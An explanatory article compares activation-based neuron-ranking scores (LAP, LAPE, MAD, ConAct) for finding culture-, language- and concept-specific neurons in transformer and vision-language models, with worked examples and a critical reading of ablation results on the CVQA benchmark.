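# How neuron-ranking methods differ in finding concept-specific neurons in transformers

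## What is a concept-specific neuron, and how is one tested?

A concept-specific neuron is a single unit in a neural network that helps it process one concept, such as Ethiopian culture, the French language or anger, and does little for anything else. Researchers look for such neurons in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Some want to learn how a model stores knowledge, and others hope to correct or erase one piece of knowledge without changing the rest. Even a fairly small model has several hundred thousand neurons, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers usually compute a score for every neuron, switch off the highest-scoring ones, and see which questions the model can no longer answer.

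The idea of a concept-specific neuron came from image recognition. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched single units of vision networks to visual concepts by checking whether the part of a picture where a unit fired most strongly coincided with the part that human annotators had labelled as a lamp, for example. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) searched BERT, an early transformer language model, for neurons tied to individual facts. It found about four per fact, and suppressing them cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average.

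Some researchers doubt that single neurons are the right thing to study. One neuron can mix several meanings, and partly for that reason, much of the field moved on to training a second model that breaks the first one's activity into cleaner features, as Wilam recounts in *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026). But there is also decent evidence for studying single neurons. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of those units, which carry exactly the same information, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so the network's own units were special in some way. For language models, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that turning one neuron's strength up or down can change the model's top answer from a state's capital (Austin) to the state itself (Texas) in most examples.

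### The MLP block and its neurons

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vectors it received. The neurons discussed here are in the MLP blocks.

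Most recent open models build this block in a form known as SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 all use it, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). If $x$ is a token's vector as it enters the block, then

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \big(\text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}, \qquad \text{SiLU}(u) = \frac{u}{1+e^{-u}}$$

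The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each expand $x$ into a longer vector. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. $\odot$ multiplies the two long vectors entry by entry, and $W_{\text{down}}$ brings the product back to the length of $x$. A neuron is one coordinate of the long vector. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that comes up often in this research, has 18,944 neurons in each of its 28 layers. The total is 530,432 neurons.

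Gerstner and Schütze (2025) follow one neuron through the formula in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Each neuron has a gate vector, an input vector and an output vector. The model takes the dot product of $x$ with the gate vector, applies SiLU, and multiplies the result by the dot product of $x$ with the input vector. It then multiplies the output vector by this number and adds it to the token's running total. For example, if the gate product is 2 and the input product is −3, SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the neuron adds about −5.3 times its output vector. If the gate product is −5 instead, SiLU gives about −0.03, and the neuron adds only about 0.1 times its output vector.

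Most studies read a neuron's activation at the gate, after SiLU and before the multiplication, and count the neuron as firing when that number is above zero. Its firing probability for a concept $c$ is then a simple share:

$$P_n^{(c)} = \frac{\text{tokens in the inputs for } c \text{ on which neuron } n \text{ fires}}{\text{all tokens in the inputs for } c}$$

If the questions about Ethiopia come to 40,000 tokens and a neuron fires on 10,000 of them, its firing probability for Ethiopia is 0.25. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, about 25% of gate outputs are positive, with clear differences between languages. The full product of gate and input is positive almost exactly 50% of the time in every language, so counting signs there would reveal very little. Counting signs at the gate is still crude, because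 Gerstner and Schütze point out that a weakly negative gate value also has an effect (SiLU(−1) is about −0.27), so a neuron that does not "fire" can still slightly change the answer.

### Pictures in the same decoder

Research on culture neurons relies on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. These models have a vision encoder that feeds into an ordinary language model, the decoder. In Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder cuts the picture into patches 14 pixels on a side and turns each patch into a vector. According to the Qwen Team, a small two-layer network then merges neighbouring patches in groups of four and outputs vectors of the same length as the decoder's word vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes these visual tokens as entering the decoder's input like any other token. The earlier LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single projection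 matrix for the conversion. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes a two-layer version that keeps one token per patch.

The same MLP neurons process words and pictures, so a researcher can record a neuron's activations on both. Qwen2.5-VL turns a 448-by-448-pixel picture into 1,024 patches and then 256 visual tokens, which is more than the number of words in most questions. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) pools visual and text tokens when computing firing probability, so a neuron's score for a culture may depend mostly on how it responds to the pictures.

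### Responding is not the same as mattering

A neuron is concept-specific in a causal sense only if it matters for the model's answers about one concept and not for its answers about others. Counting how often the neuron fires cannot establish this. A neuron that fires often on questions about Ethiopia and seldom on others responds mostly to that concept, but the model may not use it to answer. Even if the neuron does matter for answers about Ethiopia, it may matter just as much for answers about Norway.

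Neurons that respond without mattering do turn up. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes neurons selective for roles in a sentence, such as the agent or the time of an event. The researchers set the weights of these neurons to zero, fine-tuned the model on a role-labelling task, and tested it. Without its "time" neurons a model did 2.4% to 4.9% worse on time. Without its "location" or "manner" neurons it did about as well as before, and one of the larger models got 14.4% better at agents after losing its "agent" neurons. (Fine-tuning gives a model the chance to work around a gap, so this is a gentler test than switching neurons off in a finished model.)

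Dai and colleagues chose one set of neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, by estimating each neuron's contribution to the answer, and a second set by how strongly the neurons fired. Suppressing the knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29%, compared with 1.5% for the second set. The neurons in the second set were almost as active on random text (average activation 2.24) as on sentences that expressed the fact (2.47).

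Vision researchers had a small controversy over how a unit's importance to the whole network relates to its importance for one concept. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos et al., 2018) found that a unit's selectivity for one class of image was a poor predictor of how much removing it harmed the network's performance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2018) agreed about overall accuracy but also measured accuracy for each class. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a single unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%. Accuracy dropped by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Averaging over all 365 classes had hidden these drops, which is why later work measures the target concept and the others separately.

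Preserving other concepts is also weak evidence by itself that the removed neurons are concept-specific, because removing neurons that do nothing would preserve them too. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compares several methods on how well they suppress the target knowledge and how well they preserve everything else. The method that preserved the most was also weaker at suppressing the target, so its neurons probably had no strong tie to any particular knowledge.

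### The standard procedure

Researchers test for causal specificity by ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activation with zero (or, in some studies, an average value) while the model runs and observing what changes. Ablating one neuron at a time can mislead because other neurons may perform the same function and compensate, a problem that Leavitt and Morcos discuss in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). Studies of transformers therefore tend to ablate a set of neurons together. The set selected for one concept is called its mask.

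Zhao and colleagues follow the now-common method. They take multiple-choice questions about pictures from many countries from the CVQA benchmark and sort them into 25 cultures. They use only the English versions, to avoid mistaking neurons for a language for neurons for a culture. They use about half of the questions, 5,178, to find neurons and the other 5,196 only to test them. On the first half, they record every decoder neuron on the questions that the model answers correctly, compute the firing probabilities, and rank the neurons for each culture by a score, which differs between methods. The top 1% for each culture, about 5,300 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, form its mask. Setting these neurons' gate outputs to zero removes their whole contribution, because the gate output multiplies the rest of the neuron's activation. They then test every mask on the test questions of every culture.

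Testing neurons on data that wasn't used to pick them matters because, with half a million neurons and perhaps a hundred questions for a culture, some neurons will look selective by luck. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how far single neurons separated a concept from its alternatives, in units of the neurons' ordinary spread. In a representative model, the separation was about 6 on the data used to pick the neurons and about 2 on fresh data. For several concepts, the separation on fresh data was smaller than it was for made-up concepts.

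Switching off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons shows how much damage comes from losing that many neurons of any kind. In the three models that Zhao and colleagues tested, switching off a random 1% changed average accuracy by about a point or less. A much larger drop from switching off the selected neurons therefore can't be explained by their number alone. This control is still fairly lenient, because the selected neurons may also be in more sensitive layers or change more when switched off. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* includes a stricter control, in which each layer has as many random neurons as selected ones and the intervention shifts both groups equally far relative to their normal variation. On Llama-3.1-8B, intervening on the random neurons raised the model's prediction error on the target language by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

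A split or random mask does not help if the concept always appears with something else in the inputs. If every question about Ethiopia showed coffee, a ranking could not separate Ethiopia neurons from coffee neurons. For concepts in computer code, Wilam addresses this by pairing two sets of prompts. In one set the word "for" begins a loop, and in the other it appears in a comment, a name or some other role, with similar code around it. Subtracting the average activation on the second set from the average on the first removes the response to the word alone and leaves the response to the loop.

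### Reading the result

The self-effect of a mask is the change in performance on its own concept. The cross-effect is the change on another concept, usually averaged over all the others, and damage there goes by the name of off-target interference. There are two common ways to combine them. The self-cross gap is the self-effect minus the average cross-effect, and the damage ratio is the self-effect divided by the average cross-effect. Take two invented masks, with changes in percentage points of accuracy:

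| Mask | Self-effect | Average cross-effect | Self-cross gap | Damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −6 | −1 | −5 | 6 |
| Y | −20 | −19 | −1 | about 1.05 |

Mask X is more specific than mask Y by either measure, although mask Y has the larger self-effect. Five of the six points lost under mask X are particular to the target. Mask Y lowers the model's score by 19 points on questions unrelated to the target, and only one point of its self-effect is particular to the target. Its neurons probably do something that every question needs, such as handling the multiple-choice format.

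The ratio is much more sensitive than the gap to small changes in the cross-effect when the cross-effect is close to zero. If mask X's self-effect stays at −6 while the cross-effect shrinks from −0.1 to −0.01, the ratio jumps from 60 to 600, but the gap only moves from −5.9 to −5.99. An ablation can also improve the other concepts, and if they improve by 0.1 points, the ratio becomes −60, which is meaningless.

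The same problem appears in the published figures of *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, which uses a ratio of this kind with prediction error in place of accuracy. In the model SmolLM3-3B, one group of neurons raises the error by 0.331 on target languages and 0.001 on the others, for a ratio of 239. Another group, twice as large, raises it by 0.707 and 0.003, for a ratio of 204. The second group raises the error on target languages more than twice as much but ranks lower, because it also raises the error on the other languages by about 0.002 more.

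Masks with different effects can have the same gap. A mask that lowers accuracy on its target by one point and has no effect elsewhere has a gap of −1, the same as mask Y, even though its effect is weak and entirely specific to the target. The gap should therefore be reported with the self-effect and cross-effect. Zhao and colleagues also report the flip rate, the share of answers that change at all, because accuracy stays the same when as many answers become right as become wrong. Many cultures in their test set have only 100 to 200 questions, so one answer is worth between half a point and a full point, and a gap of −1 in a single culture can result from one question.

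## How do activation-based methods score a neuron?

Zhao and colleagues compare four scores for finding culture neurons: LAP, LAPE, MAD and ConAct. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) applies the same four to emotions in speech. All four start from $P_n^{(c)}$, the firing probability of neuron $n$ for concept $c$. None accounts for how strongly a neuron fires or what it contributes to the answer.

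The differences are easiest to see on a small invented example. Suppose a researcher compares three concepts, A, B and C, and wants to find neurons specific to A. The model has five neurons with these firing probabilities:

| Neuron | A | B | C | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | fires on almost everything |
| N2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | fires mainly on A |
| N3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.05 | fires on A and B |
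| N4 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | fires on B and C, seldom on A |
| N5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | almost never fires, and only on A |

The researcher would presumably want N2, but only some of the scores put it first.

### LAP: how often the neuron fires

The simplest score is the firing probability for the target concept itself:

$$\text{LAP}_n(c) = P_n^{(c)}$$

Language activation probability is based on the idea that a neuron that fires on most of a concept's tokens is probably related to that concept. The name comes from *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which used the method as a baseline for finding neurons specific to one language. In that baseline, a neuron counted as specific to a language if it fired on more than 95% of that language's tokens. Zhao and colleagues rank the neurons instead of using a cutoff.

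LAP ranks N1 first because 0.90 is the highest number in column A. The score does not use columns B and C, so N1's equally high values there do not affect its rank.

Tang and colleagues based LAP on *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), which measured how often single neurons fire but did not treat frequency alone as a sign of specialisation. To find neurons that track a token's position in the text, the paper computed the mutual information between position and whether the neuron fires, and kept neurons above 0.05. Mutual information is zero for a neuron that fires equally often at every position, even if it fires all the time. LAP uses firing frequencies without making this kind of comparison.

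A related baseline in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) assigns a neuron to a language if its activation stays above zero throughout every sentence in that language. The resulting sets of neurons are large and overlap between languages.

### LAPE: how unevenly the firing is spread

Tang and colleagues proposed language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, as a better way to find language neurons. It first divides a neuron's firing probabilities by their sum, so that they become shares adding up to one, and then computes the entropy of those shares:

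$$\tilde P_n^{(c)} = \frac{P_n^{(c)}}{\sum_{c'} P_n^{(c')}}, \qquad \text{LAPE}_n = -\sum_{c} \tilde P_n^{(c)} \ln \tilde P_n^{(c)}$$

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread, so a lower value means a more specific neuron. It is zero if the neuron fires on only one concept, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of concepts, if the neuron fires equally often on all of them. With three concepts, the maximum is about 1.10 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). N2 has shares of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, which give an entropy of about 0.74 nats.

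Dividing by the sum discards how often the neuron fires overall. N5 fires on only 2% of A's tokens, but it fires on nothing else, so it gets a perfect score of zero. A neuron that fired three times in the whole dataset, each time on A by chance, would also get zero. LAPE therefore needs a second condition to remove neurons that rarely fire.

In the original method, Tang and colleagues fed each model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They assigned one of these neurons to a language only if its firing probability for that language exceeded the 95th percentile of all firing probabilities in the model. In LLaMA-2 70B this threshold was 0.515, so a neuron had to fire on more than half of a language's tokens.

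The threshold also determines which concepts a neuron is assigned to. Entropy can't do this, because a neuron has a single LAPE score across all concepts. A neuron that clears the threshold for two languages is assigned to both, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that such shared neurons still count as specific if their entropy is low. They can even rank as more specific than N2, which has an entropy of 0.74. A neuron with firing probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0 would have an entropy of only 0.69, although it doesn't distinguish A from B. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) requires a dominant language in addition to low entropy.

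Zhao and colleagues changed the procedure for cultures, and their version ranks neurons quite differently:

1. They drop every neuron whose highest firing probability for any culture is below the 95th percentile of all firing probabilities.
2. From the rest, they keep a pool of low-entropy neurons, at most five times as large as the final mask.
3. For each culture separately, they take the neurons in the pool that fire most often on that culture.

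Entropy now determines only which neurons enter the pool, and the final ranking is by firing probability, as in LAP. Suppose the first step removes only N5 and the pool holds two neurons. N2 and N3 enter it, and N3 ranks first for concept A because its firing probability is 0.40, compared with 0.30 for N2. If the pool holds all four remaining neurons, N1 ranks first, although it has the worst entropy of the five. The original ranking by entropy would have put N2 first in both cases.

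*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds. The paper's cut-offs for firing probability are 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the higher one would remove every neuron in the example except N1. Such a cut-off is strict for a model in which only about a quarter of gate outputs are positive, and it can exclude a neuron with a clear preference just because it fires at an ordinary rate.

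### MAD: how far the neuron departs from its average

Mean activation difference, or MAD, compares a neuron's firing probability for the target with its average over all $K$ concepts:

$$\text{MAD}_n(c) = \left| P_n^{(c)} - \bar P_n \right|, \qquad \bar P_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'} P_n^{(c')}$$

This corrects LAP's main fault. N1 averages 0.89, so its score for A is only 0.01. N2 averages about 0.13, and its score is about 0.17.

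Because MAD uses the absolute value of the difference, it picks up neurons that fire much less for the target as well as neurons that fire much more, as Zhao, Schuller and Sisman state. N4 fires on 10% of A's tokens against an average of about 37%, so its score is about 0.27, the highest of the five. If the purpose is to find neurons whose removal damages A and spares the rest, N4 is a poor choice. It is already inactive on most of A's tokens, so setting it to zero changes little there, but it fires on about half of the tokens for B and C.

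An earlier version of the culture paper by Zhao and colleagues described MAD without the absolute value. It also used a neuron's mean positive activation instead of its firing probability, so the score depended on how strongly the neuron fired as well as how often, and it compared the target with the average over the other cultures. This last change doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every score by the same factor, $K/(K-1)$. Dropping the absolute value can change the ranking a lot. With the firing probabilities in the example, N4's signed score is 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40, which moves it from first place to last.

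Two 2018 papers on older translation and language models are usually cited for MAD, but neither ranks neurons by this formula. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, trained several translation models and ranked neurons mainly by how closely their activity correlated with that of neurons in the other models. They used the difference between two mean activations only in an experiment on controlling translations. To change a verb from past to present, for instance, they used it to calculate the value at which to set a neuron they had already chosen. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a linear classifier to predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the activations, and ranked neurons by the absolute size of their weights in the classifier.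 This is at least a precedent for using the absolute value in MAD. A neuron with reliably low activation on verbs helps a classifier recognise them, so a large negative weight is as useful as a large positive one. But switching off that neuron wouldn't necessarily harm the model's handling of verbs.

### ConAct: how far the top concept beats the runner-up

Contrastive Activation Margin, or ConAct, is the score that Zhao and colleagues introduced in their culture study. It takes a neuron's highest firing probability and subtracts the second highest. The neuron receives this margin as its score for its top concept and is out of the running for every other concept:

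$$\text{ConAct}_n(c) = \begin{cases} P_n^{(1)} - P_n^{(2)} & \text{if } c \text{ is the neuron's top concept} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $P_n^{(1)}$ and $P_n^{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest firing probabilities of neuron $n$. The emotion study uses zero instead of minus infinity, which has practically the same effect on the ranking. N2 scores 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 for A and comes first by a wide margin. N4 fires most on B, so it can't be included in the mask for A.

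Zhao and colleagues justify ConAct by pointing out that many neurons' firing probabilities vary a lot from culture to culture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the standard deviation across cultures exceeds the mean firing probability for 12.27% of neurons. The share is 9.57% in Pangea-7B, a multilingual vision-language model, and only 0.03% in LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. They argue that a highly variable neuron may depart far from its average without being specialised, and they expected ConAct and MAD to choose similar neurons in a model with little variation, such as LLaVA.

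These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a perfect specialist also meets the criterion. A neuron that fires for only one of 25 cultures has a standard deviation 4.9 times its mean. Neurons that rarely fire can also meet the criterion easily. The largest standard deviation in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is about 0.17, so every neuron in the 12.27% has a mean firing probability below that.

A better argument for the margin comes from simple statistics. If a neuron's 25 firing probabilities differ only by normally distributed noise, the highest will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean, but only about 0.4 above the second highest. Noise alone therefore produces much smaller ConAct scores than MAD scores. A real specialist, with one high value and 24 low ones, gets nearly the same score from both methods, so it should stand out more clearly under ConAct.

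### The example worked through

The table below gives every neuron's score for concept A, with the top-ranked neuron in each column in bold. Low scores are best under LAPE, and high scores are best under the other methods.

| Neuron | LAP | LAPE: shares → entropy | MAD: distance from average | ConAct: top minus runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | **0.90** | 0.337, 0.330, 0.333 → 1.10 | \|0.90 − 0.89\| = 0.01 | 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01 |
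| N2 | 0.30 | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 → 0.74 | \|0.30 − 0.133\| = 0.167 | **0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25** |
| N3 | 0.40 | 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 → 0.88 | \|0.40 − 0.277\| = 0.123 | 0.40 − 0.38 = 0.02 |
| N4 | 0.10 | 0.09, 0.47, 0.44 → 0.93 | **\|0.10 − 0.367\| = 0.267** | excluded (top concept is B) |
| N5 | 0.02 | **1, 0, 0 → 0** | \|0.02 − 0.007\| = 0.013 | 0.02 − 0 = 0.02 |

Each score has a different favourite. LAPE moves to N2 if a mild filter removes N5, and MAD has N2 in second place.

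N3 scores poorly under ConAct. It fires on A more often than N2 does, and eight times as often on A as on C, but it also fires on B, so its margin is only 0.02. N5, which hardly fires at all, gets the same score. ConAct therefore cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to two concepts from one that responds to none.

### Which masks can overlap

ConAct assigns each neuron to one concept, so no neuron appears in two masks as long as every concept is assigned enough neurons to fill its mask. The other three scores allow overlap, and LAP is particularly prone to it. For example, N1 ranks first under LAP for A, B and C.

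Zhao and colleagues' version of LAPE forces the masks to overlap. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 1% mask contains about 5,300 neurons, and the low-entropy pool contains at most about 26,500. The 25 masks have about 132,600 slots in total, so the average neuron in the pool must appear in at least five masks. Their earlier version assigned each neuron in the pool to its top culture, which would have prevented overlap. Whether masks overlap therefore depends on the version of LAPE, and two studies that both report using it may have selected neurons differently.

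ConAct fills the same 132,600 places with 132,600 different neurons, a quarter of all the neurons in the decoder. Probably not all of these are specific to one culture or another. The total follows from choosing 1% of the neurons for each of 25 cultures, and the neurons near the bottom of a mask may have only a slight preference for its culture. The original LAPE lets the size of a mask vary instead. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found 6,154 neurons for Spanish and only 836 for English. The damage from two masks is harder to compare when their sizes differ.

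Some of the overlap between neuron sets reflects how similar the concepts are. Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, but their counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so the average selected neuron belongs to about one and a half languages. Chinese and Japanese share about 25% of their neurons, probably because they share characters. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B and found 290 neurons common to Swedish and Danish, about three quarters of each language's set. Switching off the neurons in the Danish mask also switches off most of those in the Swedish mask, so some damage to Swedish is likely. ConAct would have to assign each shared neuron to one language, and many would probably have too small a margin to enter either mask.

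### Which concepts are in the comparison

A neuron's LAP score for concept A does not depend on which other concepts the researcher includes, but the other three scores can change with that choice.

If the researcher leaves B out of the example, N3's firing probabilities are 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. Its ConAct score rises from 0.02 to 0.35, which moves it past N2 into first place. Its entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.35, which is also better than N2's new value of 0.41. N3 now looks like the best specialist for A, although it seemed to serve two concepts when B was included.

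Adding a concept can have the opposite effect. If the researcher adds a concept D on which N2 fires with a probability of 0.29, N2's ConAct score drops from 0.25 to 0.01 and its entropy rises from 0.74 to 1.11. Its MAD score falls less, from 0.17 to 0.13, because the new concept is only one of the values in an average. With 25 concepts, adding one closely related concept would barely change the average, but it could still reduce the ConAct margin to zero.

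The choice of categories in the culture study could therefore affect a neuron's ConAct margin. The benchmark labels questions by country and language. Zhao and colleagues merged six Indian groups into one culture, four Indonesian groups into another and seven Spanish-speaking groups into a third, but kept the Amharic and Oromo questions from Ethiopia as two separate cultures. A neuron that responds to anything Indian can have a large margin because no other Indian group can be the runner-up. A neuron that responds equally to anything Ethiopian would have a margin near zero because its top culture and runner-up would both be Ethiopian.

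## Which method best isolates culture neurons in a vision-language model?

In a March 2026 study at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Zhao and colleagues tested all four scores on the same questions in three vision-language models. ConAct produced the most specific masks in two of the models, and MAD's were nearly as specific. LAP and LAPE masks affected every other culture about as much as the one they targeted. In the third model, no score isolated culture neurons well. The results clearly favour ConAct and MAD over LAP and LAPE, but it is less clear that ConAct is better than MAD.

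### The questions and the models

The questions come from *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 10,374 multiple-choice questions about 5,239 pictures from 30 countries. People familiar with each culture chose the pictures, preferably from their own photographs, wrote up to three questions about each one in the local language, and translated them into English. Each question has one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. The topics include food, sport, landmarks and public figures.

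One picture from the Marathi part of the Indian set shows tilgul, a sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery, and the question asks at which of four festivals people usually eat it. The prompt contains only instructions, the picture, the question and the options, so the model has to infer where the picture comes from. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picks the right festival, even with a random 1% of its neurons masked. It picks a wrong one when the neurons selected by ConAct or LAPE are masked.

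The other two models are Pangea-7B, designed for broad multilingual coverage, and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. With no neurons switched off, Qwen answers 57% of the test questions correctly when averaged across cultures, Pangea 49% and LLaVA 47%. Random guessing would give 25%. The paper reports averages of 64%, 58% and 51%, but these don't match the 25 accuracies it lists for each model. Qwen's accuracy ranges from 40% on the French questions to 74% on those from Singapore.

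### The main result

The table below shows the average changes when the researchers switch off the top 1% of neurons for each culture. Accuracy changes are in percentage points. The random mask has no target culture, so it has no cross-effect.

| Model | Mask | Self-effect | Cross-effect | Self-cross gap | Flip rate, own culture | Flip rate, other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Random | −0.19 | | | 4.66% | |
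| | LAP | +0.96 | +1.07 | −0.08 | 17.05% | 17.21% |
| | LAPE | +0.56 | +0.61 | −0.05 | 4.64% | 4.12% |
| | MAD | −4.64 | −1.31 | −3.33 | 12.03% | 5.96% |
| | ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 | −4.88 | 12.61% | 4.25% |
| Pangea-7B | Random | +1.02 | | | 6.45% | |
| | LAP | +1.00 | +0.89 | +0.11 | 24.10% | 23.82% |
| | LAPE | −0.74 | −0.37 | −0.38 | 6.52% | 6.18% |
| | MAD | −4.20 | −1.34 | −2.86 | 13.55% | 8.80% |
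| | ConAct | −4.33 | −0.72 | −3.61 | 12.99% | 7.34% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | Random | −0.50 | | | 7.01% | |
| | LAP | −2.50 | −2.74 | +0.24 | 17.82% | 17.74% |
| | LAPE | −4.43 | −4.44 | +0.01 | 11.44% | 11.28% |
| | MAD | −1.46 | −0.53 | −0.93 | 7.74% | 6.56% |
| | ConAct | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.76 | 9.58% | 7.63% |

(The gaps are the published ones. For LAP in Qwen, the two effects in the table would give −0.11.)

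In Qwen, masking the neurons that ConAct selects for a culture lowers accuracy on that culture by 5.5 points and on other cultures by 0.6. It changes 12.6% of the answers about that culture and 4.25% of the answers about other cultures, which is slightly fewer than a random mask of the same size changes. Masking the neurons that MAD selects does almost as much damage to the target culture and about twice as much to the others.

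LAP and LAPE fail in different ways. A LAP mask changes about 17% of Qwen's answers whichever culture the questions are about, nearly four times as many as a random mask. The masked neurons clearly matter for answering, but equally for all cultures, probably because they respond to features that all questions share. Average accuracy hardly changes because some answers go from right to wrong, others from wrong to right, and others from one wrong option to another. In Qwen, a LAPE mask changes 4.64% of answers about the culture it targets, almost exactly as many as the random mask, so removing its neurons has hardly any effect. In LLaVA, the LAPE masks do have an effect, but they lower accuracy by the same 4.4 points for every culture.

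Pangea's results resemble Qwen's. Some masks cause large drops in accuracy on a single culture's questions. ConAct's Romania mask lowers accuracy on the Romanian questions by 11.3 points, and its Ireland mask lowers accuracy on the Irish questions by 8.6. The Ireland mask changed the answers to 34 of the 163 Irish test questions, leaving 14 fewer correct. MAD's largest drops include 9.4 points for Singapore and 7.8 for Egypt, but according to an earlier version of the paper by Zhao and colleagues, MAD's masks also affected related groups, especially in Africa and Asia.

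Even the best masks leave most of the model's ability intact. Qwen scores about 32 points above guessing, and an average ConAct mask removes 5.5 of those points, roughly a sixth. The rest could depend on MLP neurons outside the mask, the attention blocks or the vision encoder. Zhao and colleagues ablated only MLP neurons in the decoder, so their results can't show how much each contributes.

In the earlier version, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the selected neurons do more damage simply because they are in more sensitive layers. They tried a random mask with the same number of neurons in each layer as a ConAct mask, and its effects were about the same as those of the ordinary random mask. They give no figures for this test, but it suggests that layer position alone doesn't explain ConAct's results.

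The two versions of the paper define MAD and LAPE differently, which should change which neurons enter the masks, yet both report the same results for these methods to the second decimal place. At least one of the descriptions therefore probably doesn't match the code that produced the numbers. ConAct's formula is the same in both versions, so this discrepancy doesn't cast doubt on its results, but it is unclear which form of MAD it beat.

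### Finer divisions: India and the Spanish-speaking countries

In the main test, Zhao and colleagues treated India as one culture and all Spanish-speaking countries as another. They also split up both groups and repeated the test on Qwen with ConAct masks.

Zhao and colleagues divided the Indian questions by language into Bengali, Hindi, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. Masking each language's neurons had a small effect on accuracy on that language's questions, from −3.0 to +4.0 points. The Marathi mask raised accuracy on Marathi questions by 4 points, and the Urdu mask raised accuracy on Tamil questions by 3.7. The Hindi mask lowered accuracy on Hindi questions by 2 points, which they read as a sign that the Hindi neurons are relatively specific. But there are only 101 Hindi test questions, so the drop amounts to a net two more wrong answers.

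The flip rates support specificity slightly more. The Hindi and Telugu masks changed about 8% of the answers for their own groups, while masks for one Indian group typically changed between 1.5% and 6.8% of the answers for another. Still, no drop here comes close to the 5.5-point average in the main test. The neurons that ConAct finds for India as a whole may respond to things that the six groups share, or a hundred questions per group may be too few to detect finer differences.

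The drops were larger among the Spanish-speaking countries. Mexico lost 6.8 points under its own mask, Chile 5.1 and Uruguay 2.3, though others lost almost nothing. However, the masks were not very specific. The Chilean mask changed 12.0% of the answers about Chile and the Uruguayan mask 11.4% of those about Uruguay, but masks for one Spanish-speaking country often changed 7.5% to 12% of the answers about another, compared with an average of 4.25% for other cultures in the main test. A mask for one of these countries therefore seems to remove a good deal that the model also uses for the others, even though all the questions were in English.

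These subgroup results depend on which groups ConAct compares. A neuron's margin for Chile could be very different if Chile is compared with six Spanish-speaking countries rather than with every group in the benchmark, and Zhao and colleagues do not specify which comparison they used.

### Why would losing neurons help?

The Marathi result is odd, because a mask that removed useful knowledge about a culture should not improve the model's answers about it. In the main test, Qwen's accuracy on the Bulgarian questions and on the Amharic questions from Ethiopia also rose slightly under masks for several other cultures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the removed neurons respond to misleading cues, so removing them works like pruning.

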